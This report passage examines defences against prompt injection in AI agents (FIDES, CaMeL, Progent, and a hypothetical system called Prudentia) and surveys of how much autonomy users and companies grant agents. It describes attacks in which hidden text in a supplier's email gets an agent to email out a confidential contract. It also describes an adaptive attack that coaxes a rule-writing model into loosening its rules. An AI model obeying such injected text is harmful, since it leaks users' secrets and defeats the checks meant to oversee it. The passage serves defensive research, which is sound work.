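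The zero is less impressive than it looks because tasks such as upvoting a post never required Prudentia to open text written by a stranger. Kolluri and colleagues expect FIDES to perform about as well on these tasks. The WASP results show that the method suits tasks where the user has already given the agent all the information it needs, but Marta's requests usually depend on the contents of an email.

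### Wrong labels and wrong approvals

The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct. This was easy in the benchmark because Costa and colleagues knew where every attack would appear, and they labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. Marta's employer wouldn't know where attacks will appear. If it labels everything on the shared drive as trusted, that includes the PDF quotation the supplier sent last month and anything hidden in it.

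A forgotten label can be just as harmful. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announces a version of FIDES for developers, warns that the software treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. An outsider's text could then trigger any action, and a secret file could go to anyone. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted and secret would be safer, but an agent with many unlabelled tools would keep stopping. Microsoft has asked developers whether they would accept a stricter default for trust.

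The tools must also be trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues exclude attacks in which someone has tampered with a tool or its description. In the WASP test, they also assumed that scrolling and opening a new tab were harmless on the test's sites, so the agent could do both in an untrusted context.

The weakest assumption is that people will stop every harmful request they are shown. Kolluri and colleagues' finding that no attack succeeded on AgentDojo depends partly on this assumption, but Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Prudentia would show people fewer requests, which may help them concentrate, but an endorsement carries more risk than a single approval.

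Suppose Marta endorses the supplier's email because she knows the supplier and the message about oak prices looks genuine. Her endorsement also makes the hidden paragraph trusted. If the model follows its instructions and emails the rival's contract to the attacker, the software allows it, because the agent chose the action in a trusted context and a sending tool needs to satisfy only one of the two rules. Without the endorsement, Marta would have had to approve the outgoing email separately. Approving each action is more tiring than endorsing a message once, but it gives her more chances to notice that something is wrong.

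An endorsement screen could reduce this risk by displaying the email as plain text, which would reveal white writing on a white background, and by listing the actions the agent plans to take. Kolluri and colleagues leave the screen's design to future work, though they suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data.

Some harms remain even if the labels and approvals are correct. An injection can still corrupt a summary, since the quarantined model reads the attacker's text. An outsider may also learn something from the order in which an agent uses its tools, much as Ayush Paul learned a user's name from a sequence of page visits. To block such leaks, Costa and colleagues would have had to forbid almost any outward action after the agent had read a secret, which they considered too restrictive.

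The rules also don't cover overreach or honest mistakes. An agent that misunderstands Marta's request and deletes the wrong folder may not have read any untrusted content, in which case the first rule allows the deletion. Kolluri and colleagues accept that information-flow control can replace approval only as a defence against attackers. A company that removed every other approval after installing Prudentia would lose its protection against such mistakes.

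### Harder tasks and attackers who adapt

AgentDojo may also make these systems look more useful than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it learns more. An agent can therefore do well by fixing a plan at the start and ignoring every later instruction. But real websites and documents contain many instructions that the agent should follow, such as a request to log in before paying.

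Li and colleagues wrote 60 harder tasks that all require replanning and contain at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. The tasks average about seven steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's. CaMeL completed far fewer of them than its AgentDojo score would suggest, because it relies heavily on its first plan. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) reports a similar result with GPT-4o-mini. Defences built into the system around the model withstood adaptive attacks better than most alternatives, but they completed very few AgentDyn tasks even without an attack.

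Li and colleagues didn't test Prudentia, but endorsement is designed for tasks like these. Prudentia would probably complete more of them than CaMeL, though it would interrupt the user whenever an outside instruction has to lead to a consequential action. Its results on AgentDojo are a poor guide to how often this would happen in an ordinary working day.

There is less evidence about attackers who know the defence and adjust to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks defeated most of the filters and trained models. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues pointed out that researchers had tested rule-based systems mainly against fixed lists of attacks, and then ran an adaptive test of Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use and the values it may pass to them. The attack tried to get the model that writes Progent's rules to loosen them by presenting the harmful action as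 a routine step that was already authorised.

Without a defence, standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time. Progent reduced this to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%.

This is encouraging but weak evidence for Prudentia. The test covered one defence, one type of adaptive attack and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording may have been less persuasive to the agent. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds its own security tools on the same principle. Unlike Prudentia, Progent doesn't track where data came from. An attacker facing Prudentia would therefore have other targets, such as a source with the wrong label or a user willing to endorse a plausible email.

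### Versions that developers can use

Parts of this research have reached products, mostly as experiments. On 20 May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers have to switch on. By default, FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model and sends it to a quarantined one. It blocks any action that breaks a rule or, if the developer prefers, asks a person.

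GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has experimental support for this approach in the command-line version of its Copilot coding agent. In June, it covered only selected GitHub tools. GitHub's server for connecting agents can label material from public projects as public and untrusted, and material from private projects as private and trusted. Treating private projects as trusted is convenient but risky, because they can contain text that someone copied from outside.

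GitHub also uses labels in Agentic Workflows, its system for automating work on software projects. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a small separate program that enforces rules on what an agent may read and write. According to GitHub, the system can judge an item by its author's connection to the project and remove anything below a chosen level of trust before the model receives it. If the filter removes strangers' bug reports, the agent doesn't need approval to guard against them, but it also can't help with those bugs.

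None of these products worked like Prudentia in mid-2026. Prudentia's main addition to FIDES is giving the planning model the labels and rules, which Microsoft's June article still listed as future work. Microsoft has published a gateway that labels data from selected tools for its own mail and Teams services. To connect another service, such as a supplier's ordering system, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write code that carries the labels through the tool, and choose or write a rule for when the tool may run.

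## How much independence users give agents in practice

AgentDojo's scores come from simulated offices, so researchers need usage records to learn how much freedom people give agents in their own work. The companies that run the models hold most of these records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is probably the most detailed public analysis. When it was published, Claude Code still asked for approval by default.

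### Whole sessions and single tool calls

Anthropic used two sets of records. The first came from Claude Code, its own product, so the researchers could follow a session from start to finish and see when the agent stopped or the user interrupted it. Nearly all the work in this set is programming. The second came from the public interface through which thousands of customers run their own agents on Claude. It covers more kinds of work, but the researchers had no reliable way to group a customer's requests into sessions, so they analysed 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls one at a time.

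The researchers couldn't read these records themselves for privacy reasons, so they had Claude score each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, based on the call, the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 that it could do substantial harm. Higher autonomy scores meant that the agent seemed to be operating independently rather than following explicit instructions. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. Claude had no fixed criteria for each number, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any single one.

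Scoring calls separately also misses the dangers of combining them. Agents that monitored email and alerted people to urgent messages averaged 7.5 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk. The low risk score seems fair if the worst outcome is a needless alert. If such an agent can also send data out, it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, because it already has access to a private inbox and reads messages from strangers.

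### From approving to interrupting

In Claude Code, the researchers measured how long each turn lasted, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

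Experienced users were more likely to let Claude act without approving each action, but they also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic thinks that as users come to trust Claude, they switch from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

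That is plausible, but the people with 750 sessions were unusually heavy users. The approval figures cover users who signed up after 19 September, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Users' reasons for interrupting are also only weak evidence that they were monitoring for safety. They most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but none of the common reasons clearly involves stopping a dangerous action.

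On complex tasks, Claude stopped on its own more often than users interrupted it. Across all its stops, it offered a choice between approaches in 35% and sought approval or confirmation before an action in 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that Claude can recognize its own uncertainty to some degree, though the study doesn't show that it asked at the right moments.

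### Safeguards and irreversible actions

In the sample from the public interface, 80% of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the calls seemed irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls.

People were involved less often in more complex tasks. Claude detected a person in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people may check individual steps least often in the tasks with the most room for error.

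Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none. But customers may review an agent's work later, outside the records used in the study, and the figures would not include those reviews. The true rate of human involvement could therefore be above or below 73%.

The 0.8% comes to about 8,000 of the sampled calls, and it is low partly because programmers can undo most edits. A larger share of an office assistant's calls would be irreversible. If Marta's assistant makes four calls to read the supplier's message, find the contract and check old prices, then sends a reply, one call in five is irreversible. Agents that make many calls, as coding agents do, also count for more in the sample.

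### Can models handle more independence than they get?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people allow them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes, so users might seem to allow the model about a seventh of the time it could manage.

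METR's five hours is how long a person would need for the task, while the 42 minutes is how long the model ran. If the model worked ten times as fast as a person, 42 minutes would cover seven hours of human work, which exceeds METR's figure. METR's tests also had no user to consult and no real consequences, and few employers would leave an agent alone with tasks it fails half the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the measures aren't directly comparable and states in a footnote that it doesn't reason across them. Yet it concludes in the main text that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

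Anthropic has two other arguments. The first is that the longest turns grew smoothly. If better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped at each release. This is decent evidence that something besides model capability mattered, such as trust or product improvements, although people adopt new models gradually, which would also smooth out a jump. The smooth growth doesn't show that earlier models could have worked safely for longer.

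The other argument relies on data from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Anthropic released stronger models in those months, so staff may have intervened less because Claude needed less help. If so, the independence they gave Claude was keeping up with its ability.

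Turns can be short for reasons unrelated to mistrust. Many requests are small, and a faster model finishes the same work in less time. A programmer may also want to test one change before asking for the next. Running time can also exaggerate independence. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on records from companies that use Claude Code, put the 99.9th percentile of running time at 94 minutes in spring 2026. But in a small sample of these long runs, one agent spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test process to finish, and another resumed every ten minutes to check something and produced nothing. Jellyfish's one-minute median is not very informative, because one minute is the lowest value its formula can give.

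Jellyfish also found that the longest runs with Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after people started using it, then settled near 90 minutes, within the previous model's range. Users seem to have tried giving the new model more independence, then returned to their earlier habits.

### What people still decide

Anthropic doesn't seem to have repeated the February measurements. Its closest later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It measures independence by who makes the decisions and how much Claude does after each prompt, which avoids the problem of idle time.

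On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to around ten actions overall, with about eight when the user kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude controlled the planning.

Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for people it rated as experts in the task and five for novices, a gap of 140%. But experts also tend to do different work. After the researchers adjusted for the type and value of the task, among other things, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% more actions, or about 41% in total. Some runs may therefore be short because the user can't describe the job precisely, and giving the agent more permission wouldn't change that.

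Users can also make a decision without judging independently. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, although the researchers had assigned the agent's preference at random. A record of such a session might show the person making a planning decision that the agent had largely shaped.

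The overhang may still be real. To test it, a company could randomly assign users of the same model to different numbers of stops, then compare how much they finished and what went wrong. The higher pull request count among auto mode users isn't enough to establish the overhang, because users weren't randomly assigned to that mode.

Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, though it worked fully autonomously in none of it. Software screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 of the over one billion decisions that month. The models also improved between March and August, so the rise doesn't show how much of this work the March models could have led.

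### How organisations restrict agents

Companies building agents for customers or staff give them less independence. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners for *Measuring Agents in Production*, focusing on 86 systems already in use or in a pilot, and interviewed 20 teams. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

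The main reason was reliability. Errors add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and nobody corrects it, it will complete ten steps without a mistake only 60% of the time. Sixteen of the 20 teams had therefore fixed the broad sequence of work in advance. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) also argues against the overhang, on the grounds that employers limit autonomy because current models aren't reliable enough for long unsupervised work. The paper dates from January, and models have improved a great deal since, but its argument fits what the teams described.

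In these organisations, 69% of the deployed agents retrieved confidential data. The organisations more often limited what an agent could do with the data than barred access to it. One agent, for example, could investigate faults in live systems and write reports for engineers, but couldn't change anything. In five of the 20 case studies, connecting the agent to older systems with existing security and compliance requirements limited its functions or where the team could use it. This is the best evidence from researchers that security rules reduce what agents do, though the sample is small.

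Industry surveys from 2026 report much larger effects, but the companies behind them sell security or data management products. The access-control company Apono commissioned a survey of 250 senior security staff, carried out in December 2025, according to IT Brief UK. CIO Influence reports that 98% of respondents said security and data concerns had slowed deployments, added review steps or reduced the scope of projects, a figure that does not separate extra sign-offs from cancelled projects.

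However, in an Economist Enterprise survey of more than 800 business respondents, supported by the security company Rubrik, 90% said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate them, according to a release carried by AAP (2026). Both results could be accurate, since a company can delay a launch by months and still go ahead before its security team is ready.

### What the limits cost

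The time agents spend waiting is the easiest drawback to measure. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck on what agents produce. Agents in that study spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Approval prompts probably cause little of this idle time, because Anthropic's staff use auto mode by default. The agents were more likely waiting for someone to read a result or give the next instruction. An idle agent also matters little if its user is busy with something more important. Hochstein points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Among the systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 66%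 could take minutes or longer to respond, so a short wait for approval would often do no harm.

Even without the waits, people would still need to review agents' work. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents write. Hochstein notes that engineers and researchers would need 424 hours to read a week's output, more than the 168 hours in a week. One engineer complained that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as they would in an emergency, which makes it harder to decide what to read first.

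Limits can also make an agent's work worse. On benchmarks, CaMeL and FIDES completed fewer tasks than unprotected agents, but there is little comparable evidence from real offices. Knowing which functions Lockdown Mode switches off doesn't tell us how much worse Marta's answer becomes when the oak prices are two months old. Some limits may improve results. Stopping an agent after five steps takes time, but it can let the user catch a mistake before the agent builds on it.

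Hardly anyone has measured the work that organisations never give to agents. Pan and colleagues focused on systems that had reached at least a pilot, so their main results leave out projects that a security team rejected at the start. SecurityBrief UK reports that companies had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31% of agent pilots, but pilots also end because they cost too much or don't work. A security practitioner writes in SC Media that pilots have failed because tight restrictions made the agents ineffective, but gives no figures.

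Surveys of attitudes and delays come closer to measuring lost work. In Okta's *Survey*, 83% of leaders named data leakage as a barrier to adopting agents, but that figure doesn't measure how many gave up a project because of it. SecurityBuzz's *AvePoint Report Finds AI Adoption Outpacing Enterprise Oversight* describes a survey in which 86% of organisations had delayed AI agents over data security and management concerns. For generative AI projects in general, the average delay was nearly six months. Delayed projects may still go ahead, so this measures postponed work better than lost work. The refusals in Salerno and colleagues' survey are more direct evidence, but they describe what individual practitioners intend, not what organisations have given up.

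A company's policy may also block more of an agent's work than the company intends. Fortune (2026) reports that only 39% of companies in a survey by the security company Thales could fully classify their data. A company that doesn't know which files are confidential can't block an agent from only those files. If Marta's employer closed the whole shared drive to be safe, her assistant would lose access to last year's public price lists and the delivery calendar as well as the contracts.
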